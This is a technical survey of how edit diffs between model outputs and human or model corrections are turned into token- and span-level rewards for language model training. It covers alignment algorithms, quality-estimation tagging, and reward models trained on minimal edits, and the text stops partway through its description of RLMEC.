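# Token-level and span-level rewards derived from edit diffs

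## Corrections as a source of word-by-word training signal

Edit-derived rewards use corrections to train language models. An editor, either a person or a second language model, revises a model's text. A program then compares the two versions and produces an edit diff, a list of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the correction. Training encourages the words the editor added, discourages those the editor removed, and mostly leaves the rest alone.

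Most training on human judgement uses a single score for a whole response, or a single preference between two responses, so training has to infer which words were responsible. Corrections are more specific because they show which words an editor changed. But editors also change words for reasons other than error, so a correction doesn't always mean the original words were wrong.

### Tokens, policies and rewards

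A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything generated so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model emits a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

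$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ contains the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ is whatever chooses the next action. In this setting, the policy is the language model being trained, and each action is a token. A reward is a numerical score for how good the result was.

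*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three steps for deriving rewards from human opinion and training on them. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Lambert notes that imitation updates the model per token, while preference learning works on the whole response, and that only preference learning shows the model what to avoid. Edit-derived methods try to give feedback on individual tokens, including negative feedback.

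### PPO and DPO

Two training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is reinforcement learning proper. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards what scored well. PPO needs a reward for every token, but the reward model supplies only one score per response. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the conventional solution, which assigns that score to the final token and zero to every other token. Each token's reward also includes a small penalty, proportional to $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

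Another network, the value model, estimates at each position how much reward is still to come. Comparing that estimate with what actually follows gives the token's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (0.2 is a common choice) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. A token-level reward replaces the row of zeros with rewards for individual tokens.

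Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and without sampling new responses. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt with a label saying which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as PPO, high reward with a penalty for drift, and show that its exact solution ties the reward of a response to how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Substituting this into a standard model of human choice, in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between two rewards, gives a loss that needs only the policy and the reference model:

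$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The better response is $y_w$ and the worse one is $y_l$. The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the policy makes each response than the reference model does. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the two scores. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so each score is too, with every token weighted equally. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes reweighting the tokens of rejected responses, objects to this equal weighting because a token counts in full whether or not it had anything to do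 with the rejection.

### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an output are responsible for its overall quality. A single score per output helps with this, but only over many samples. If a model sometimes gives the right date and sometimes a wrong one, the wrong date will appear more often in low-scoring responses, and over enough samples the average update will make it less likely. But the score for any one response doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

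This problem gets worse as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on it, estimates that a solution takes about 500 tokens for a school-level maths exercise and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang calls this crude but says it works for shorter responses.

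*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a database query that is correct except for the selected column. The query also receives credit under other rewards, such as one for correct format, and this credit outweighs the penalty for the wrong column. Because all tokens share one advantage, training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column.

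### What a correction adds

Suppose a model has produced this (invented) sentence:

> The drug was approved in 2012 and it cuts the risk of stroke by half

and an editor has turned it into this:

> The drug was approved in 2015 and halves stroke risk in adults under 65

The editor has done three different things.

| Original | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2015 | The year was wrong |
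| it cuts the risk of stroke by half | halves stroke risk | The editor likes it shorter |
| (nothing) | in adults under 65 | The original left out a limit on the claim |

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people who use writing and coding assistants make edits like these anyway, because they need the output fixed. They add that one edit can serve as a text to imitate, as a preference pair in which the correction is preferred, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. None of these uses depends on where the changes fall, but diff-based methods also use that information.

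The case for training on corrections is most explicit in work on models that describe images. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between a better and a worse response into three parts: the behaviour people prefer, superficial features that accompany it, and random variation in wording. When annotators rank two independently written responses, these parts are mixed together, and a model needs a lot of data to separate them. Yu and colleagues instead asked annotators to correct the segments that did not match the image. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the two versions should have differed only in the preferred behaviour.

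That reasoning depends heavily on the instruction. Annotators asked to correct false statements about a picture have little reason to change the style. The editor of the stroke sentence had no such instruction, and "halves stroke risk" reintroduces the variation in wording that the correction was meant to keep out.

### Four premises

Going from "the editor changed this word" to "training should push on this word" takes four premises.

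1. What was changed was wrong.
2. What was wrong was changed.
3. The changed token is the responsible token, meaning that replacing it, with the rest of the text regenerated or held fixed, would have removed the failure.
4. Placing reward there trains better than scoring the whole response.

Authors seldom state premise 1 outright. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It turns minimal edits into token-level rewards and explicitly assumes an editor "making changes only when they enhance alignment with human values". Its editor was a language model instructed to change little, which makes the assumption easier to accept than it would be for a busy professional with house rules and habits.

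*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about edits by busy professionals. It examined notes from 30,000 medical encounters that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had then edited. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one edit whose clinical content the model's input does not support, though the share of individual edits could be a good deal lower. These clinicians were not necessarily mistaken, since a doctor may remember something from the consultation that never reached the model. But such edits are bad training targets. If nothing in the model's source material mentioned age, adding "in adults under 65" improves the sentence, but the model could only learn to produce such phrases by making them up. The paper also separately categorizes personal edits, such as replacing prose with bullet points or using a favourite abbreviation.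 These are the clearest exceptions to premise 1, because nothing was wrong with the original text.

Errors can also survive an edit. Misra and colleagues allow for users who improve a response only partly and leave it well short of the best version. They take this as a reason to learn from the pair of original and edited responses instead of imitating the edit, because a partly corrected text is still better than an uncorrected one. This argument is weaker for single words, because an error the editor overlooked looks the same in the diff as a word the editor checked and approved. For example, in *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) penalise the words of the original that a revision removes or replaces, but not the words that survive.

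Guo and colleagues describe the removed words as bad actions, which restates premise 3. This seems right for the year, since changing 2012 to 2015 and nothing else removes the error. The omission is harder to explain this way because the original has no wrong word there. The token closest to being responsible is the end marker right after "half", but the correction has an end marker too, so the diff may show it as unchanged. Even the year is open to doubt. If the model had no good information about the date, the mistake was arguably writing "in", which nearly committed it to naming one, and "in" is the same in both versions. For this reason, Zhang defines credit as the expected outcome with the actual token minus the expected outcome with an alternative from the same starting point. An edit diff provides one alternative but doesn't include the outcome for either token.

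Premise 4 is about results. It could hold even where the other premises are shaky, because a rough indication of where the problem lies may be better than none. It could also fail even if the others hold. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their way of allocating reward works, and training on whole responses is a stronger alternative than it may appear. When DPO trains on the stroke pair, the words "The drug was approved in" have the same preceding text in both responses, so their contributions to the loss cancel exactly, and the year is the first word that contributes to it.

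There is also a hint that DPO can locate errors without edits in its training data. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) took a model trained on ordinary preferences between summaries and gave it a summary of a post about a job offer. They planted two errors in the summary, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. Scoring each token by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ picked out the planted errors, while the scores of the other tokens stayed largely the same. This is a demonstration on chosen examples, and Rafailov and colleagues present it as qualitative. Even so, edit-derived rewards have to beat a method that may already find some of the errors without edits. They often have to do so on short texts, where spreading credit evenly does the least harm; the responses that Yu and colleagues collected averaged 64 words.

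### Edit precision and edit recall

Premises 1 and 2 can both be measured. Edit precision is the share of changed tokens that were wrong, and edit recall is the share of wrong tokens that were changed.

The original stroke sentence has 15 tokens, counting each word as one. A word-by-word comparison that makes as few changes as possible keeps seven of them ("The drug was approved in", "and", "risk") and marks eight as changed. Only "2012" was wrong, so edit precision is 1/8 and edit recall is 1/1. "Stroke" is one of the seven words marked unnecessarily; it occurs in both versions and was marked only because it moved. The missing age limit affects neither figure, since both count tokens of the original and the omitted words aren't in it.

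Edit recall also counts an error as caught when the editor changes the wrong word without correcting the claim. Suppose the trials had found that the drug cuts the risk by a third. Then "half" would also be wrong. The editor changed it to "halves", so edit recall would be a perfect 2/2 even though the false claim is still in the text.

Both measures need a way to identify errors that does not depend on the edit, and the obvious one is to have people mark the error spans directly. Annotators usually give a reason for marking a span but no replacement, whereas the reason for a correction has to be guessed. Marking can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses to highlight what they liked and disliked and give reasons, compared with 419 seconds to simply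 choose the better response.

However, it is not a gold standard, because annotators in that study had negligible agreement on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to annotators not having to mark everything they noticed. Wu and colleagues, whose annotators marked irrelevant and false passages, also found little agreement on exact boundaries, but reasonable agreement on which sentence or part of a sentence was at fault. They recorded missing information only for the whole response.

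CH-Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the disliked spans and let it edit beyond the highlighted words where necessary, because replacing one word often means adjusting the words around it. Some of the shortfall in edit precision therefore comes from grammar rather than from the editor's own preferences.

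## How a diff turns a correction into labels

The count of eight changed words in the stroke sentence depends on an alignment, which pairs words of the original with words of the correction. An editor working in a text box leaves only the original and the corrected text, so a program has to reconstruct the alignment. It usually looks for the fewest edits that would turn the original into the correction. The editor may have made different edits, such as deleting half the sentence and retyping it.

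### The shortest edit

The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Let $a$ be the original and $b$ the correction, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of $a$ and the first $j$ words of $b$. Reducing $i$ words to nothing takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ words from nothing takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. All other values follow from smaller ones:

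$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,\,j)+1 & \text{delete } a_i\\ D(i,\,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } b_j\\ D(i-1,\,j-1)+c & \text{keep } a_i \text{ or substitute } b_j \text{ for it}\end{cases}$$

The cost $c$ is 0 if the two words are identical and 1 if they differ. Here is the table for a fragment of the stroke sentence, "it cuts the risk", which became "halves stroke risk":

| | (start) | halves | stroke | risk |
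|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cuts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives a distance of 3, but that number alone doesn't provide any labels. As Jurafsky explains in the lecture slides *Minimum Edit Distance*, the program must also record which neighbour each cell's value came from, then trace the path back from the last cell to the first. A diagonal step on this path is a keep or a substitution, a step up is a deletion and a step left is an insertion. In the fragment, the last step is diagonal and adds nothing to the distance, because both texts have "risk" there.

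An alignment function can compute the right distance and still produce the wrong labels. In 2022 a contributor found this bug in NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing. The contributor's note, *fix edit_distance_align()* (yzhaoinuw, 2022), explains that the table was correct, but the trace-back moved to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number and broke ties in a fixed order. In the table above, that rule first moves up from the last cell, which marks "risk" as deleted even though the editor kept it.

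For the whole sentence the distance is 8, and a correct trace-back gives this:

| Original | Correction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| The drug was approved in | The drug was approved in | keep |
| 2012 | 2015 | substitute |
| and | and | keep |
| it | halves | substitute |
| cuts | stroke | substitute |
| the | (nothing) | delete |
| risk | risk | keep |
| of | in | substitute |
| stroke | adults | substitute |
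| by | under | substitute |
| half | 65 | substitute |

These are the eight changed words counted earlier. "Stroke" is among them because "risk" and "stroke" swapped order, and the alignment runs strictly left to right, so the program can keep only one of them.

The diff's worst error involves the age limit. The correction added "in adults under 65", but the diff shows it as a replacement for "of stroke by half". The two phrases are related only in that both were left over at the end of the sentence. A substitution counts as one edit, while a deletion and a separate insertion count as two, so the program pairs leftover words regardless of their meaning. As a result, this diff contains no insertions.

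### Ties

Several alignments often share the lowest cost. The fragment has three, each of which deletes one of the words "it", "cuts" and "the" and replaces the other two. All three mark the same original words as changed, so the choice among them has little effect on the labels here.

Other ties change which words are marked as wrong. *Recent Trends in the Use of Deep Learning Models*, a survey of grammar correction (Naghshnejad, Joshi and Nair, 2020), gives the example of an editor changing "only can" to "can only". It describes the Levenshtein result as deleting "only", keeping "can" and inserting "only" after it, which takes two edits. Keeping "only" and moving "can" also takes two edits, as does substituting both words. Depending on how the program breaks the tie, it marks the first word, the second or both.

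The labels also depend on how much a substitution counts. Goldwater's *MED example*, from another set of lecture slides, aligns STALL with TABLE and counts each substitution as 2, and several cells of the chart can be reached from two or three neighbours with the same total. With that weight, the stroke sentence has a distance of 15, and keeping "stroke" gives the same total as keeping "risk". The weight therefore decides whether "stroke" is certain to get a change label or "risk" might get one instead.

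One way to choose among alignments is by meaning. In *Interactive Text Generation*, Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) needed edits for a simulated user who revises a draft towards a target text. They point out that many edit sequences connect the same two texts, since one can always delete everything and start again. They aligned words by the similarity of their vectors in BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, and found the results more natural. This should help with pairs like "by" and "under", but it makes the labels depend on a second model's measure of similarity.

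### From edits to OK and BAD

Reading labels off a diff comes from quality estimation in machine translation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a correct one to compare it with. Translators correct the machine's output, and a program compares the two versions to label each word. WMT's *Shared Task* (2013), a competition at the main yearly workshop on machine translation, introduced word-level quality estimation. It used three labels (good, delete and substitute), and a simpler variant merged the last two.

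Two years later, WMT's *Shared Task* (2015) used only the labels GOOD and BAD, and its organisers described the goal as detecting errors. Much as before, a program aligned each translation with its post-edit, this time made by crowdsourced translators, and labelled the differences. Later editions call the labels OK and BAD. The label names have shifted from describing what the editor did to a word towards judging the word itself, though no new evidence supports that judgement.

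The alignment tool came from translation edit rate (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference translation and divides by the reference's length. Besides the usual insertions, deletions and substitutions, it allows shifts, which move a run of words to another place. A shift counts as one edit, however long the run is and however far it moves.

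Snover and colleagues compare a machine translation with an independent human one. The machine translation puts "this week" at the start, uses "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia", and leaves out "American". TER counts one shift, two substitutions and one insertion. That makes four edits for 13 reference words, or 31%. Snover and colleagues note that the two sentences mean the same apart from "American", so three of the four edits don't correct an error.

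For HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), annotators correct the machine's output with as few edits as they can, and the score measures the distance from the output to that correction. The average edit rate was 33.5% against these corrections, down from 49.6% against four ordinary references. A post-edit therefore gives much cleaner labels than a comparison with a good translation written independently, at least when the annotators try to change little.

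### Moved words

Shifts don't help with "stroke" in this case. Finding the best combination of shifts and other edits is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so TER searches greedily. It tries possible shifts, applies the one that most reduces the remaining edits, and repeats until no shift reduces them. Moving "stroke" in front of "risk" lets the program keep both words, but it leaves three words at the end of the original to pair with the four words of "in adults under 65", which requires an extra insertion. Eight edits remain after the shift, the same as before, so TER doesn't apply it.

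If the editor had left out the age limit and ended the sentence at "halves stroke risk", the shift would have cut the remaining edits from eight to seven, and TER would have accepted it. Snover and colleagues accept such shifts, even though the shift itself counts as an edit and leaves the total unchanged, because they found the resulting alignments more correct. So whether "stroke" counts as changed depends on whether the editor added an unrelated phrase at the end of the sentence.

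In 2015, the organisers of the word-level tasks switched shifts off, saying this would avoid noise in the labels. A moved word therefore counts as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. They left shifts on when computing the HTER score for the whole sentence, so a sentence's score and its tags can come from different alignments.

### Alignment that knows some grammar

Researchers in grammatical error correction have put more effort into alignment because they want to tell learners what kind of mistake they made. *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments* (Felice, Bryant and Briscoe, 2016) replaced the flat cost of a substitution with a graded one. Naghshnejad and colleagues describe this cost as the sum of differences in dictionary form, part of speech and spelling. In their worked example, replacing the misspelt "companys"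 with "companies" has a cost of 2/9, while replacing "propaganda" with "publicity" has a cost of 9/10. The method also recognises reordered phrases such as "only can", so the program doesn't have to mark one of the words as the error.

This approach became the basis of ERRANT, the standard tool for extracting and classifying edits in English. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025) describes ERRANT's cost function in the same terms. The approach works well when a correction replaces a word with a closely related one, as most learner errors require. Rewritten text is harder to align. In the stroke sentence, "of stroke by half" and "in adults under 65" follow nearly the same grammatical pattern, a preposition and a noun followed by another preposition and an amount, so a cost function based on parts of speech assigns this false pairing a lower cost.

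ERRANT doesn't handle every move either. According to *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023), its edit extractor doesn't account for words that move to a distant position, which is one of several reasons it wasn't used in that work. Changing "risk of stroke" to "stroke risk" moves words only a short distance, but it isn't a plain reordering because "of" disappears.

Even specialised tools can label the same correction differently. *Advancements in Arabic Grammatical Error Detection and Correction* (2023) shows one sentence pair for which a general scorer for grammar correction, a plain Levenshtein alignment, a tool called ARETA and the paper's own method give different results. The paper's method first compares words letter by letter, then merges or splits neighbouring words wherever this lowers the total edit distance. Without such a step, a word mistakenly split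 in two is labelled as a substitution and a deletion.

### Subwords and spans

Most alignment tools work on whole words, but training rewards the language model's tokens, which are subwords. A program therefore has to convert the word labels into subword labels.

The simplest approach is to run the alignment on subwords from the start. Suppose an editor changes 2012 to 2015, and the tokenizer splits these into "20" and "12", and "20" and "15". A subword diff keeps "20" and marks only "12", which seems more accurate than marking the whole year. But small pieces also match by accident. If the editor replaces "cuts" with "halves" and the tokenizer splits both before the final "s", the diff can keep that "s" as though the editor had approved it.

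In *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation*, Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) labelled subwords by direct alignment, then converted the labels back to words, marking a word BAD if any of its subwords was BAD. This introduced a 10% error compared with aligning the words directly.

Their fix gives the word-level label priority. If a word is OK, all its pieces are labeled OK. If a word is BAD, its pieces keep their labels from the subword diff, unless that diff marks none of them as BAD, in which case every piece is labeled BAD. Removing the fix from one of their English–German systems lowered its agreement with the reference tags from 0.562 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They call the benefit small but stable.

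The labels also depend on how the diff treats case and punctuation. Snover and colleagues count a wrong capital letter as an edit, but the WMT organisers ignored case when they ran the same kind of alignment, so correcting "us" to "US" produces no BAD tag.

The last choice is how to group changed tokens into spans. In the stroke sentence, the changed words of the original form three runs: "2012", "it cuts the" and "of stroke by half". One of the three runs contains the factual error, compared with one of the eight words, so the same edit looks much more precise when measured by span. A program that bridges single kept words would also count "and" and "risk" as changed, joining the three runs into one span of ten words.

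In grammar correction, Felice and colleagues follow the alignment with rules that decide which neighbouring edits belong together. When an editor changes "look at" to "watch", for example, word-by-word alignment produces a substitution and a deletion, though a reader would call it one edit. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), a survey, notes that ERRANT's scores, which are used to compare systems, remain sensitive to how edits are divided. Span-level rewards are sensitive to this too, because every token in a span receives the same number.

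### Missing words and gap tags

Suppose the editor had only added "in adults under 65" to the end of the stroke sentence. The alignment keeps all 15 original words and inserts four. The inserted words have no counterpart in the original to mark, so every original word is labeled OK, even though the sentence was misleading enough for someone to correct it.

Quality estimation had this problem for its first few years. The 2018 edition of WMT's *Shared Task* addressed it by labelling the gaps between words as well. Each gap gets a single tag, which is BAD if any words are missing there, however many, and OK otherwise. With a gap before the first word and one after every word, a sentence of $N$ words has $2N+1$ tags. The stroke sentence has 31, and the last would be BAD because the correction adds the age limit there.

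Omissions are common enough for this to matter. *OpenKiwi* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019), which presents a quality estimation toolkit, includes a German translation from the 2018 training data that differs from its post-edit by eight edits. Four of them are insertions, so labels on the translated words alone would miss half of the corrections.

The organisers also tagged the source text, which offers a second way to locate an omission. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe one version of this tagging in *MLQE-PE*, a dataset of translations and post-edits in 11 language pairs. A program aligns the source sentence with the machine translation and marks a source word BAD if it has no counterpart in the translation, or if the editor deleted its counterpart. The BAD tags show which part of the input the system failed to translate. This method only works when there is a source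 that contains the missing content, and the stroke sentence may not have one.

Mistakes in the alignment also affect the gap tags. In the full correction of the stroke sentence, the program pairs every added word with some leftover word of the original. The diff therefore has no insertions, so all 16 gaps are tagged OK and the one real omission isn't marked as an omission. If a substitution counted as two edits, the program could report four deletions and four insertions instead. Some gap would then be BAD, but whether it came before "of" or after "half" would depend on how the program broke a tie.

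In language model training, a penalty for an omission has to attach to a token the model generated, but the model generates no token for a gap. The natural choice is the token right after the gap, which the model wrote where the missing words should have started. If the omission is at the end of the text, this is the end marker. Alternatively, a method can leave the omission in the original text unpenalised and reward the inserted words in the correction, where they are ordinary tokens.

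### The same tags twice

With so many settings, two groups could easily derive different tags from the same post-edits. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INDICQE-APE*, a collection of 126,754 machine translations in nine language pairs, eight of them involving a South Asian language. Many of its sentences had post-edits but no word tags. Before adding tags, Kanojia and colleagues ran their procedure on sentences that already had published tags and compared the results.

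The comparison covered 33,119 sentences and 633,988 tokens. Agreement between the two sets of tags, measured by the Matthews correlation, was 0.963. This measure is 1 for identical labels and 0 for labels no better than chance, and a program can't inflate it by tagging everything OK. The two sets matched on 98.3% of tokens and differed on roughly 11,000. The published tags marked 37% of all tokens BAD. Kanojia and colleagues then used the procedure to tag another 40,685 sentences.

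Agreement was between 0.969 and 0.973 for translations into English, 0.929 for Marathi and 0.898 for Malayalam. Kanojia and colleagues connect this variation with word structure. A Malayalam word can express what takes several words in English, so one wrong ending makes the whole word BAD. The tokenizer, which splits text into words, also matters. One made for Indian languages reproduced the published word sequence exactly for 96% of sentences, while a standard general-purpose one did so for 66%, and for only 31% in Malayalam.

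These figures are good evidence that different people will get nearly the same tags from the same two texts and the same tokenization. The figures are not evidence that the words tagged BAD are wrong, because both sets of tags come from the same post-edits. If the translators had rewritten every sentence purely to suit their taste, the agreement could have been just as high. Two programs with the same settings would tag the stroke sentence identically, and both would mark "stroke" as BAD.

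Kanojia and colleagues describe the new tags as still derived from post-edits. Such tags may not match the errors people mark independently, and this has to be tested separately. One reason to expect a difference is an English–Chinese example from Fomicheva and colleagues, who present their word labels as a measure of editing effort. The translation has an HTER of 1.00, or about one edit per word, but annotators gave it 73 out of 100, a score that, under their guidelines, means the translation closely preserves the meaning of the source.

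## Reward models trained on minimal edits

A diff can only label text that someone has corrected, but during reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new, unedited responses. A reward model trained on past corrections predicts how much reward each token of these responses should get. The main designs differ in who makes the edits and how directly an edit determines a token's reward.

### Averaging token rewards

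Xu and colleagues took pairs of responses from AlpacaFarm, a test bed for methods that learn from preferences. They prompted the language model Claude 2 to make the less preferred response in each pair more helpful with minimal changes. The edited version replaced the preferred response as the better response $y_w$, and the unedited version served as the worse response $y_l$.

Their reward model outputs a number $r_t$ for every token, based on the prompt, the token and the text before it. The reward of a response with $T$ tokens is the average of these numbers:

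$$R(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, as DPO does. The loss is $-\log\sigma(R(y_w)-R(y_l))$, so minimising it raises the average $R(y_w)$ relative to the average $R(y_l)$.

To see what this does to single tokens, let $K$ be the tokens the edit kept, $C_w$ the new tokens in the correction and $C_l$ the tokens of the original that the edit removed or replaced. If every kept token has the same reward in both texts, the gap is

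$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\Big)\sum_{t\in K} r_t+\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in C_w} r_t-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in C_l} r_t$$

If the two texts are also equally long, the first term is zero and the unchanged part drops out. Training then raises the rewards of the words the editor added and lowers those of the words the editor removed. Xu and colleagues present this shorter loss as an approximation.

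Neither condition holds for the stroke sentence. The original has 15 words and the correction 14, so each kept word still has a weight of 1/14 − 1/15, or 1/210, which is negligible with seven kept words. The other condition matters more. The words "The drug was approved in" follow the same text in both versions, so they must get the same rewards. But "and" follows 2012 in one version and 2015 in the other, and nothing in the loss forces its two rewards to be equal. The loss pushes the reward for "and" down in the original and up in the correction, as it does for the changed words. Only the network's tendency to score similar inputs alike keeps the two rewards close.

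The loss also pushes every changed word of the original down equally. "2012" and "stroke" each have a weight of 1/15. The reward model can learn to treat them differently only from many pairs, in which wrong years appear often in the worse text while "stroke" appears in both the better and the worse text.

Claude's edits often changed the length more than the stroke example did. One original in the paper explains machine learning in 89 words, none of them plainly wrong. The "minimal" correction has 138 words, keeping about 86 of the original words and adding phrases such as "over time" and a new closing sentence. If every word had a reward of 1, the kept words would lower the gap by 0.34 and the new words would raise it by 0.38, so the kept words would affect the gap almost as much as the new ones.

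When an editor only adds words, the formula has a simpler reading. Suppose the editor adds $n$ words with average reward $m$ to an original of $T$ words, and the original words keep their rewards. Then

$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\frac{n}{T+n}\,\big(m-R(y_l)\big)$$

Training therefore teaches the reward model to score added words higher than the average word of the original. Omissions then have some effect on training, since adding the missing age limit earns reward, but adding padding earns the same reward.

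Using these rewards in PPO can also bias the length of responses. Adding 1 to every token's reward raises both averages by 1 and leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine the rewards' zero point. But PPO adds up the rewards along a response, so it favors longer responses if the typical token's reward is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. Xu and colleagues don't report the lengths of their models' responses, so it is hard to say whether this happened.

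### What the edited data contributed

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate against Davinci003 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
| PPO, edited data, one reward per response | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| PPO, edited data, token-level rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

The edited data accounts for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained. The token-level rewards account for the other 0.4, which is well within the margin of error. They may still have made training faster, since PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

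Even the 4.7-point gap is uncertain. Xu and colleagues copied the figure for ordinary PPO from the AlpacaFarm paper, so differences in setup may explain part of it. Claude models also both edited the training data and judged the results, so a policy that has learned to write what Claude tends to add should score well whether or not people like those additions.

The edited data had an even larger effect on the reward model, whose accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose from 58.2% to 85.2%. Minimal edits may train the reward model to judge quality better, or edited pairs may be easier to tell apart because the better text is usually the one Claude edited. Both explanations are possible because the paper doesn't specify whether the test pairs contained edits.

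*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models on image captions in which a program has changed one fact. For comparison, it also reports a model trained to prefer human captions to machine captions of the same images. Those pairs differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy. This model scored 0.36 on a standard test, below chance, and consistently picked the caption with more false statements. The result supports Yu and colleagues' argument for corrections, but a correction that lengthens the text from 89 to 138 words brings back some of those differences.

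### Labelling tokens directly

*TLCR* (2024) gives the reward model labels for single tokens. GPT-4 compares the two responses in a preference pair, reasons about why one is better, and revises the worse one with as few edits as possible. A Levenshtein alignment then labels the removed and replaced words negative, the new words positive, and the kept words neutral. A discriminator network learns to output 0 for negative tokens, 1 for positive tokens, and 0.5 for neutral ones. During PPO, its output $D$ becomes a reward of $2D-1$, between −1 and 1.

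This gives the rewards a fixed zero, because the target for a kept word is exactly 0. It also makes clear what they measure. A discriminator that fits its labels perfectly outputs the average label for a given token in a given context. The reward is then

$$r_t = P(\text{the editor added it}) - P(\text{the editor removed it})$$

where the probabilities are shares of all the times that token appears in that context in the training data.

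The size of a reward depends on how predictable the edit is. Suppose ten responses contain a phrase like "cuts the risk by half", and the editor replaces it in nine of them with a single verb because the verb is shorter. The phrase then appears eleven times in the training data, ten times in the originals and once in a correction. Nine of the eleven have a negative label, so the phrase would get a reward of about −0.8. Now suppose one in five of the years given in the responses is wrong, the editor corrects them all, and the discriminator can't distinguish right years from wrong ones. The wrong years have negative labels, but their replacements have positive labels equally often, so every year, right or wrong, would get a reward of about 0. A consistent preference can therefore produce a strong training signal while a serious error that is hard to detect produces almost none. Averaging over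 many edits removes the effect of an editor's random choices, but the effect of the editor's habits remains.

### Using a rewriter's probabilities

The discriminator in *TLCR* has to detect errors without access to the right answer. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes this easier by giving the reward model the right answer. Its method, RLMEC, is for questions with a known solution, such as maths exercises. The reward model is a language model that rewrites wrong solutions, and its token probabilities serve as rewards.

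To train the rewriter, Chen and colleagues collected wrong solutions from the model they wanted to improve. They gave Claude 2 each question with its reference solution and the wrong attempt. Claude 2 located the first wrong step, counting each sentence as a step, and corrected the solution from there on, changing as little as possible. They then trained a smaller model, the rewriter, to do both tasks from these examples.

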